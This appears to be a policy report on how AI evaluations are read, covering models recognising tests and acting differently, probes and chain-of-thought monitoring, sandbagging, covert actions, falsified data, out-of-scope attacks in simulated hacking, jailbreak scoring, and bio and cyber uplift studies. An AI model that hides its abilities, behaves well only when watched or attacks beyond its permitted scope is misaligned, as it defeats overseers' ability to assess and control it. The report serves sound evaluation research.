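A model that held back only during tests would first have to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. They scored the answers using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, each company's newest release scored higher than its older ones.

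The models may have separated test transcripts from real ones partly through cues that have little to do with testing. Ordinary chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, where coding work was more common. A model that labeled every chat a test and everything else real would score about 0.60, well below the actual scores, so the models must have used other cues as well. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model would raise the possibility of a test unprompted.

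Developers look for unprompted awareness by searching the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues report that the rate of such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2026, Anthropic described the rate in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model also made more such remarks than its recent predecessors, though another of Anthropic's measures suggested the opposite.

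How often a model shows awareness of being tested depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI had Astra continue more than 54,000 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the model showed this awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra showed it in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and 50.6% at the maximum. These figures are minimums, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

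### Do they act differently because of it?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI's system card therefore separates "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI classifies cases by having another model read the chain of thought, and it acknowledges that this cannot establish whether the reasoning caused the behaviour.

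In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness of being tested evidently made o3 behave better, so an ordinary test would have made the model look safer than it was.

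Other research has found much smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which a reasoning model's remarks about being tested made little difference to what it did. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that tested 25 models for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model complies with requests when it believes its answers are being observed. Only five had a gap above 1%. These findings don't necessarily contradict Apollo's, because the effect may vary with the model and the test. They do mean that a high rate of awareness alone doesn't show that a result is wrong.

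Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. AISI, which ran the exercises, could not tell whether this reasoning influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the exercises exaggerate the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

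Testers sometimes decline to draw a conclusion when a model seems to know it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But Apollo had three days for testing and Astra often showed awareness of being tested, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

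Most of this evidence concerns propensity, or how a model tends to behave. A model that recognises a capability test will underperform only if it also has a reason to, and it might instead use that recognition to cheat and score too high. A law that restricts models based on their capabilities is therefore less vulnerable to evaluation awareness than one that relies on tests of their behaviour.

### Should outside testers see inside the model?

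In May 2026 Apollo argued that outside testers need access to models' internals. The EU Code requires elicitation that minimises the risk of a model deceiving its testers, including by sandbagging. Apollo argued that testers who see only a model's answers cannot meet that standard, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Reading the chain of thought helps, but a model may not write down everything it has recognised. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned such awareness in 0.8%.

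With deeper access, testers could look for such signs themselves. They could also suppress the internal patterns associated with test awareness and see whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo notes that the Code already counts access to internals, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a developer's own testers. Apollo wants outside testers to have equivalent access unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

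Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, and it overstates one step of its argument. It says evaluators must assume that test awareness materially affects every result obtained without deeper access, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the studies that found little effect. A developer's own staff could also use internal access to meet the Code's standard on deception, so the stronger reason to give it to outsiders is that they could check what the developer reports.

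Security is an obvious objection, because a leading model's internal numbers are valuable to thieves and giving more organisations access makes a leak more likely. OpenAI has encrypted its saved copies of Astra and tightened control over who can use them. Apollo replies that outside testers could work in protected, isolated environments, but concedes that researchers still have to settle the technical details.

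The methods are also immature. In the auditing game, the testers used probes, which are simple programs that look for patterns associated with deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but the models' harmless quirks set off false alarms, and the testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of test awareness inside all six open-weight models it examined. It reports a best AUROC above 0.7 for each, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the method could still make many errors. Researchers also can't independently confirm a figure like Anthropic's 6.5%, because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test.

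Because these methods are immature, there is reason not to let a developer use a clean probe result as proof that its model hides nothing. Immaturity is a weaker reason to refuse access, since outsiders cannot check or improve methods they cannot try. The evidence is better for letting outside testers train the model, which Apollo also requests. In the auditing game, training on correct examples was the only method that recovered everything the models had hidden. To use it, testers would need the developer's permission and someone to supply a correct answer to a dangerous task.

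## Does success on a test mean danger in the world?

Suppose testers have brought out everything a model can do, and it answers hard virology questions better than most virologists. Whether this puts anyone in more danger depends on who can use the model, what skills and materials they have, what defences they face, and how many of them can try. The questions don't cover these conditions. A test has external validity to the extent that its results hold under them.

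A simple formula shows how these facts combine:

extra harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

An uplift study estimates the part in brackets. Suppose a model makes success 1.4 times as likely. If one attempt in 20 would have succeeded without it, the model adds two successes per hundred attempts. If only one in 100,000 would have succeeded, it adds four per million. The ratio therefore means little without the baseline success rate. A model might also increase the number of attempts by making people more confident, and an uplift study can't measure that effect because the researchers recruit everyone who takes part.

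### From virology questions to a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems that arise in specialised laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the top-scoring model got 43.8% right, while virologists got 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies could once cite scores below expert level to help rule out a risk. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so companies can no longer make that argument. But a high score doesn't show that a beginner could use the model to make a virus.

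Righetti helped run a trial that tested this more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

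For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carries a fluorescent marker. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

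| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. But the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

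Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

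### Why the trial doesn't settle the question

Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. With only nine completions in total, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The trial is better evidence against the very large effects that many people expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27%, and Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat when they saw the results.

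The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and whether newer ones would help more depends on why these helped so little. One explanation is that the tasks require *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, improving the written advice may not help much.

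The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 participants in the model group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them made the right product, which seemed to point to a lack of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

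According to the same analysis, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to poorly written prompts. That is good reason not to treat the 2025 result as current, but it doesn't show that novices with a newer model would finish the sequence. The 29 may also have been more able than the others, in which case 41% overstates how easy the hands-on work was.

Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience offers little protection against biological misuse because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But few people in either group completed the later tasks, so basic skills alone were not enough for most of them to finish the sequence.

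### Other users and newer trials

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The closest newer evidence comes from computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study covered eight sets of biosecurity tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. This is strong evidence that models help beginners with planning and analysis, but the participants did no laboratory work.

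Models working alone often did better than the novices they were assisting, so the novices were not making full use of them. The same may have happened in the laboratory, where 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. People with more practice using AI might gain more from the same model.

Experts might also gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents let experts test many more designs than before. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped with cell culture, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. These trials will be more difficult to run, because it is harder to recruit experts and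 to define success at new research.

Even a large uplift in the laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. The trial supplied a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and the US government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The research organisation RAND recommends several layers of defence, including limits on access, screening of materials and detection of misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an informed guess, but it suggests that they expect other obstacles to prevent much of the effect.

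A law could not sensibly require a trial like this before every release. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and developers released four leading models while it ran. In his post for METR, Righetti proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model after releasing it.

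### A simulated attack on a company network

In cybersecurity the model can carry out the attack itself, so much less depends on the user's skill. AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and finally take data from a protected database.

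AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had finished before, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

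The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It was small, had no defenders, and lacked common security software. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Both findings matter to legislators because a hospital with old software may be much closer to the simulation than a large bank is.

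Other researchers have started to add defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), models completed some realistic attack tasks, including altering malicious code to get past a machine's defences. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two networks while another AI agent defended them. It broke into one network every time, but every experiment on the other ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Two networks are too few to show which defences work, but the results show that the danger from a model can depend on the network it attacks.

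Some evidence also comes from real systems. AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own research platform. In two weeks, the team found and fixed several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. People directed this work, so it doesn't show what a model would do alone, though agents under test have broken into real companies' systems. The exercise also shows that the same ability can reduce risk if defenders use it first.

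Cyberattacks also differ from the biology case in access and scale. Each attempt to grow a virus takes a person, a laboratory and weeks of work, whereas one person can run many copies of a hacking agent against thousands of networks. A 30% success rate against weakly defended networks would therefore be very serious. Keeping the best models closed limits who can do this, but perhaps not for long. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) goes further and concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network without human help.

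### Testing the model or the whole system

Attackers use a model together with a harness, other software and their own expertise. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that tests which ignore this credit the model with abilities that belong to the whole system. They planted nine flaws in a small program and used a very small language model to look for them. The system found all nine, almost entirely because it also had conventional tools: pattern-matching software, handmade test inputs and a crash detector. Without the handmade parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

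The researchers had tuned their system on the same nine flaws and tested only one size of model. They accept that the experiment can't show that systems matter more than models in general. It does show that a system's score of nine out of nine can badly overstate the ability of the model inside it.

Their other experiment tested jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. An automated judge scored 40% of 225 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read those responses and found no usable instructions for causing harm in any of them, partly because the judge had counted some refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o, the rate fell only from 60.9% to 45.8%. On the judge's figures, a purchasing rule that rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both. One person's single reading is weak evidence that Claude's rate was exactly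 zero, and three automated graders put it between 1.9% and 11.6%, but all three still rated GPT-4o as much worse.

A dispute in June 2026 had similar causes. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Nobody had an agreed way to measure what the jailbreak added to what people could already do. The government lifted the restriction within three weeks, after its researchers tested the safeguards. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result.

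Before a model is released, a regulator can test only the model itself, because nobody has yet built most of the systems that will use it. Riegler and colleagues largely accept this objection to their argument. They call model testing necessary, and they concede that the difficulty of predicting what others will build is the best argument for restricting access to a model.

Another reply is that building a good harness takes expertise, so most would-be attackers can do little without a powerful model. Riegler and colleagues answer that laws on AI hacking mainly target governments and organised criminals, who have that expertise, and that anyone can copy a harness once someone publishes it. Their answer is persuasive for hacking by states, but weaker for a law concerned with how many amateurs could do serious damage, at least until the harness is public.

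The proposal would place the duty to assess a system on whoever builds the harness and controls what the system does. The EU AI Act has no clear role for that party. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training, and building a harness uses none. Criminals would ignore such a duty, so the proposal covers only the companies and testers that report or rely on capability figures. The duty would make those figures more accurate, but regulators would still need to test the model before release.

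## When can a test result show that a model is safe?

A developer that wants to release a model usually hopes its tests will support a rule-out claim, for example that the model cannot break into company networks. Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has the ability to do so under those conditions, even if it fails later. A failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed that time.

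Test results are therefore lower bounds on what a model can do, and it may be capable of far more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When security researchers at Google gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% with a single attempt at each and 100% with several.

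### What a rule-out claim assumes

In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list three assumptions that must hold before a model's failure on a test can show that it is not dangerous.

The testers must have thought of every way the model could cause the harm. If they test only its technical hacking skills, they will miss a model that gets into networks by tricking employees.

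The test tasks must also be good stand-ins for the dangerous task, which testers usually cannot try for real. Failure on a stand-in is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the stand-in. A model that can cause the same harm another way could fail the test and still be dangerous.

Finally, the testers must have elicited the model's abilities well enough for the threat in question. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think testers only need to be better at eliciting them than the attackers they are worried about. A helpful-only model and permission to train it can give testers an advantage, but the advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Testers can probably outperform amateurs, but they may not outperform a hostile state, and they can't easily find out because states' capabilities are classified.

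The standard is much higher for a model that might cause harm on its own, because it could use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. It might also find an attack no human had considered. Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming that tests had brought out all of such a model's abilities.

Developers also use tests to predict what their next models will be able to do. They look for *precursors*, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. But the gap between the two abilities might be shorter than the time between tests, or a single improvement might produce both at once. A record of accurate forecasts could give developers more confidence, but the dangerous abilities may appear before there have been enough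 generations of models to establish that record.

### Declare, justify or stop

Barnett and Thiergart want laws to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify each one, except where publication would alert attackers to new methods. Outside experts would review the justifications. If a developer didn't list its assumptions, or the experts found its justifications inadequate, development would have to stop. For high-risk systems, the experts would need to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

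The duty to declare and justify would be useful even without the duty to stop, because an expert can dispute a stated assumption more easily than a general assurance of safety. Anthropic already does something similar voluntarily in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report's case that misaligned models (those with aims their developer did not intend) pose little risk in high-stakes settings consists of eight claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". The report also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

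The duty to stop is more drastic than it may look. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. A regulator who agreed would have to stop every system it considered high-risk, even if the tests had found nothing wrong. That may be the right policy, but a legislature that wants to halt these systems should debate doing so explicitly.

### How much does a failed test tell us?

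In Barnett and Thiergart's view, a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Whether they are right about a particular test depends on how likely the testers were to miss the ability. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then fails the test. If a model without the ability always fails, the chance that this one has it is now

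P(has the ability, given failure) = 0.20m / (0.20m + 0.80)

where m is the chance that the testers would miss the ability if it were there. With a careless test that misses it 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 13%. With a thorough test that misses it 5% of the time, the chance falls to 1.2%, which is strong evidence, though not proof.

Failure on easy tasks is especially informative. If a model has good tools and many attempts and still cannot find a textbook flaw in a short program, it is very unlikely to be able to take over a well-defended network. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model might pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so one that barely fails could still be dangerous. This is a good reason not to treat a narrow failure as evidence of safety, but it is much weaker when the model fails by a wide margin. The best models now pass many of the easy tests,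 so developers have fewer clear failures to cite.

The harder problem is that nobody knows m. The testers in AISI's auditing game missed one of the two sandbagging models at each stage.

Laws in other fields accept evidence that falls short of proof. Civil courts decide cases on the balance of probabilities. Drug regulators approve medicines after trials too small to reveal rare side effects, then watch for those effects in ordinary use. But there are two reasons to be stricter with AI. Patients in a drug trial are roughly like the patients who will later take the drug, whereas attackers deliberately look for whatever the testers missed. Also, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model the way a regulator can withdraw a drug from sale.

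### Could better science provide an upper bound?

Some of these weaknesses come from a lack of money and people. A good set of tests for a single risk can take a small team months to build, and most existing sets check only a few of the ways the harm could happen. With more tests and better research on elicitation, testers could forecast a range of ability instead of claiming that a model can't do something. For example, they might estimate a 95% chance that someone who spent $1 million improving the model over the next four years could not raise its ability above a stated level. A law could then restrict the model if the top of the range crossed a threshold.

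This would not be a guarantee. *Black-box* tests, which look only at what a model does, cannot rule out that methods invented later will give it an ability it now seems to lack. Ruling this out would take a scientific understanding of models that nobody has. But a legislature may not need a guarantee if the forecasts are reliable.

If each new harness usually adds a little less to a model's score than the last, we can predict future gains fairly well from past ones. If a new harness sometimes multiplies the score without warning, the predicted range will be too wide to be useful. The evidence is mixed. The jump from 5% to 71% on CyberSecEval 2 and the difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses suggest that large surprises happen. But OpenAI's extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. Researchers could settle much of this by testing many models with many elicitation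 methods. If the gains proved unpredictable, that would be a reason to give rule-out claims less weight.

### When OpenAI could not rule an ability out

Developers already have to decide what to do when their tests can't show whether a model is safe. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons such as biological ones, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards meant for models that give such help.

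OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act through tools. It treated the model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry while acknowledging it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), the rating triggered extra safeguards, including expert review of suspicious requests. NTI's *Risky Business* praised this precautionary approach as an example for other developers.

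In February 2026 OpenAI gave its first precautionary High rating for hacking, to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI chose a benchmark for each skill. A model that fell short on any of them probably wasn't High, but a model that did well on all three might still not be. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

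An outside test showed how uncertain the rating was. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports strong results on individual tasks, but the model completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. If a law had required proof of High ability before safeguards applied, OpenAI could have released the model without them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful to distinguish the rating from proof, calling the model "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

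OpenAI's method has the weakness that Barnett and Thiergart identify in stand-in tasks, since a criminal may supply the skill that a model lacks. OpenAI had also judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High because it was not consistent enough, but on CVE-Bench, the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, that model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges, so the difference is about one challenge. OpenAI considered other evidence too, but a regulator should be wary of treating two models very differently because of a gap that small.

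### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest rating for hacking, if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for the model Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary".

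On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached Critical. By then, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the benchmark had leaked, so it built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. While working on them, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Better elicitation could only add to these successes. OpenAI still had to judge whether they showed that Astra could attack "many" systems, because each success proves the ability only for the system Astra attacked.

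OpenAI released Astra two days later, relying on its safeguards to keep the risk low. Tests can prove that a safeguard can fail but not that it will always hold, the same asymmetry as in tests of ability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past the hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers will also try methods that were not in the tests.

OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is an improvement, but Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted scope in AISI's simulated exercises. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that traps like these can reveal bad behaviour but can never provide robust evidence of good behaviour.

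Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI later postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic still makes rule-out claims about the most serious weapons risks. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

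Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which performed much like Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. This resembles OpenAI's reasoning before February that a model cannot do a dangerous task if it lacks something essential to it. But the judgement about Opus 5.5 depends partly on the one about Mythos 5.1, so a mistake in the earlier judgement could carry over. One possible source of error is under-elicitation, where a test fails to bring out everything a model can do. In one test of Mythos 5.1, which involved designing RNA sequences, the model could use only one million tokens.

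Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for earlier models. If the CB-2 judgement is wrong, those safeguards should limit the damage.

The wording of a threshold also affects how easily a developer can rule out that its model has crossed it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 from one concerning help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to one requiring a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears to describe a more advanced ability, which a developer could more easily claim its model lacks. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that the company has also begun to put less weight on yes-or-no findings and more on overall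 assessments of risk.

### How much evidence should a law demand?

Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to show that a model is safe before they continue. Others want strong evidence of danger before governments regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who said when he vetoed an AI safety bill that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". It also cites an article by 17 researchers who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse.

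Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence is not neutral, because development continues while people wait and the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Tobacco companies used calls for more proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

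The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse calls for evidence, but not that people who call for evidence about AI are wrong. Casper and colleagues make a better argument by distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while *process* rules govern how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a poor reason to postpone process rules such as duties to assess and report risks, because these produce the missing evidence. Process rules also usually cost developers much less than a ban.

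For substantive rules, the standard of evidence should depend on what is at stake. In the simplest case, a restriction is worth having if

chance of harm without it × cost of the harm > cost of the restriction

Suppose the restriction would prevent the harm entirely, and the chance of harm without it equals the chance that the model has the dangerous ability. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the restriction, restricting the model is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1%. The thorough test in the earlier example left a 1.2% chance, so even that result would not justify an unrestricted release. If the harm would be only ten times as bad, the limit rises to 10%. The thorough test would then be good enough, but the careless one, which left a 13% chance, would not. Testers can help estimate the chance, but legislators have to decide how much weight to give the harm and the restriction.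 They do this whenever they set a standard of evidence, even if they never state the numbers.

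## How are test scores over-read in policy debate?

Legislators who have to set a standard of evidence rarely read the tests. They usually get a single number from a headline or a briefing, for example that a model can do five hours' work or that China is eight months behind. Even a correct number can mislead them if whoever passed it on left out the test conditions.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. People debating whether AI would soon do lawyers' work often cited the figure. In 2024 Eric Martínez re-examined the figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. The percentile appeared to come from February sittings in Illinois, which attract many people who failed the previous July. Compared with people who sat the exam in July, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile.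 Compared only with people who passed, it scored around the 48th percentile overall and around the 15th on the essays.

These percentiles differ because they compare GPT-4 with different groups of test-takers. Martínez also questioned the essay marks, because the graders had not followed the official marking guidelines. It would have been fairer to say that GPT-4's reported score was high enough to pass and about average among people who pass. The score is also weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could advise a client.

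### Five hours of work

METR's time-horizon chart has held attention for much longer. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying it for signs that AI progress is speeding up or tapering off. The chart measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model usually finishes much sooner. Many readers instead think it shows how long a model can work alone. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, said that AI keeps doubling "the amount of time it can stay on task".

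Forecasts that draw on the trend can also influence legislators. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that he would guess there was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. He leads the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model uses time horizons. In January, METR (2026) had published a list of the measure's limits by one of the measure's main authors, who noted that changing one assumption in the Project's model, about how quickly the trend will steepen, can move the forecast arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Kokotajlo presented his figure as a personal guess, and a senator should not treat it as a measurement. At the same hearing, METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony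 to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The chart's headline figures use a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at that rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve behind both figures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. With that value, the model would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. It would therefore fail many tasks much shorter than its "five-hour" horizon and complete many longer ones.

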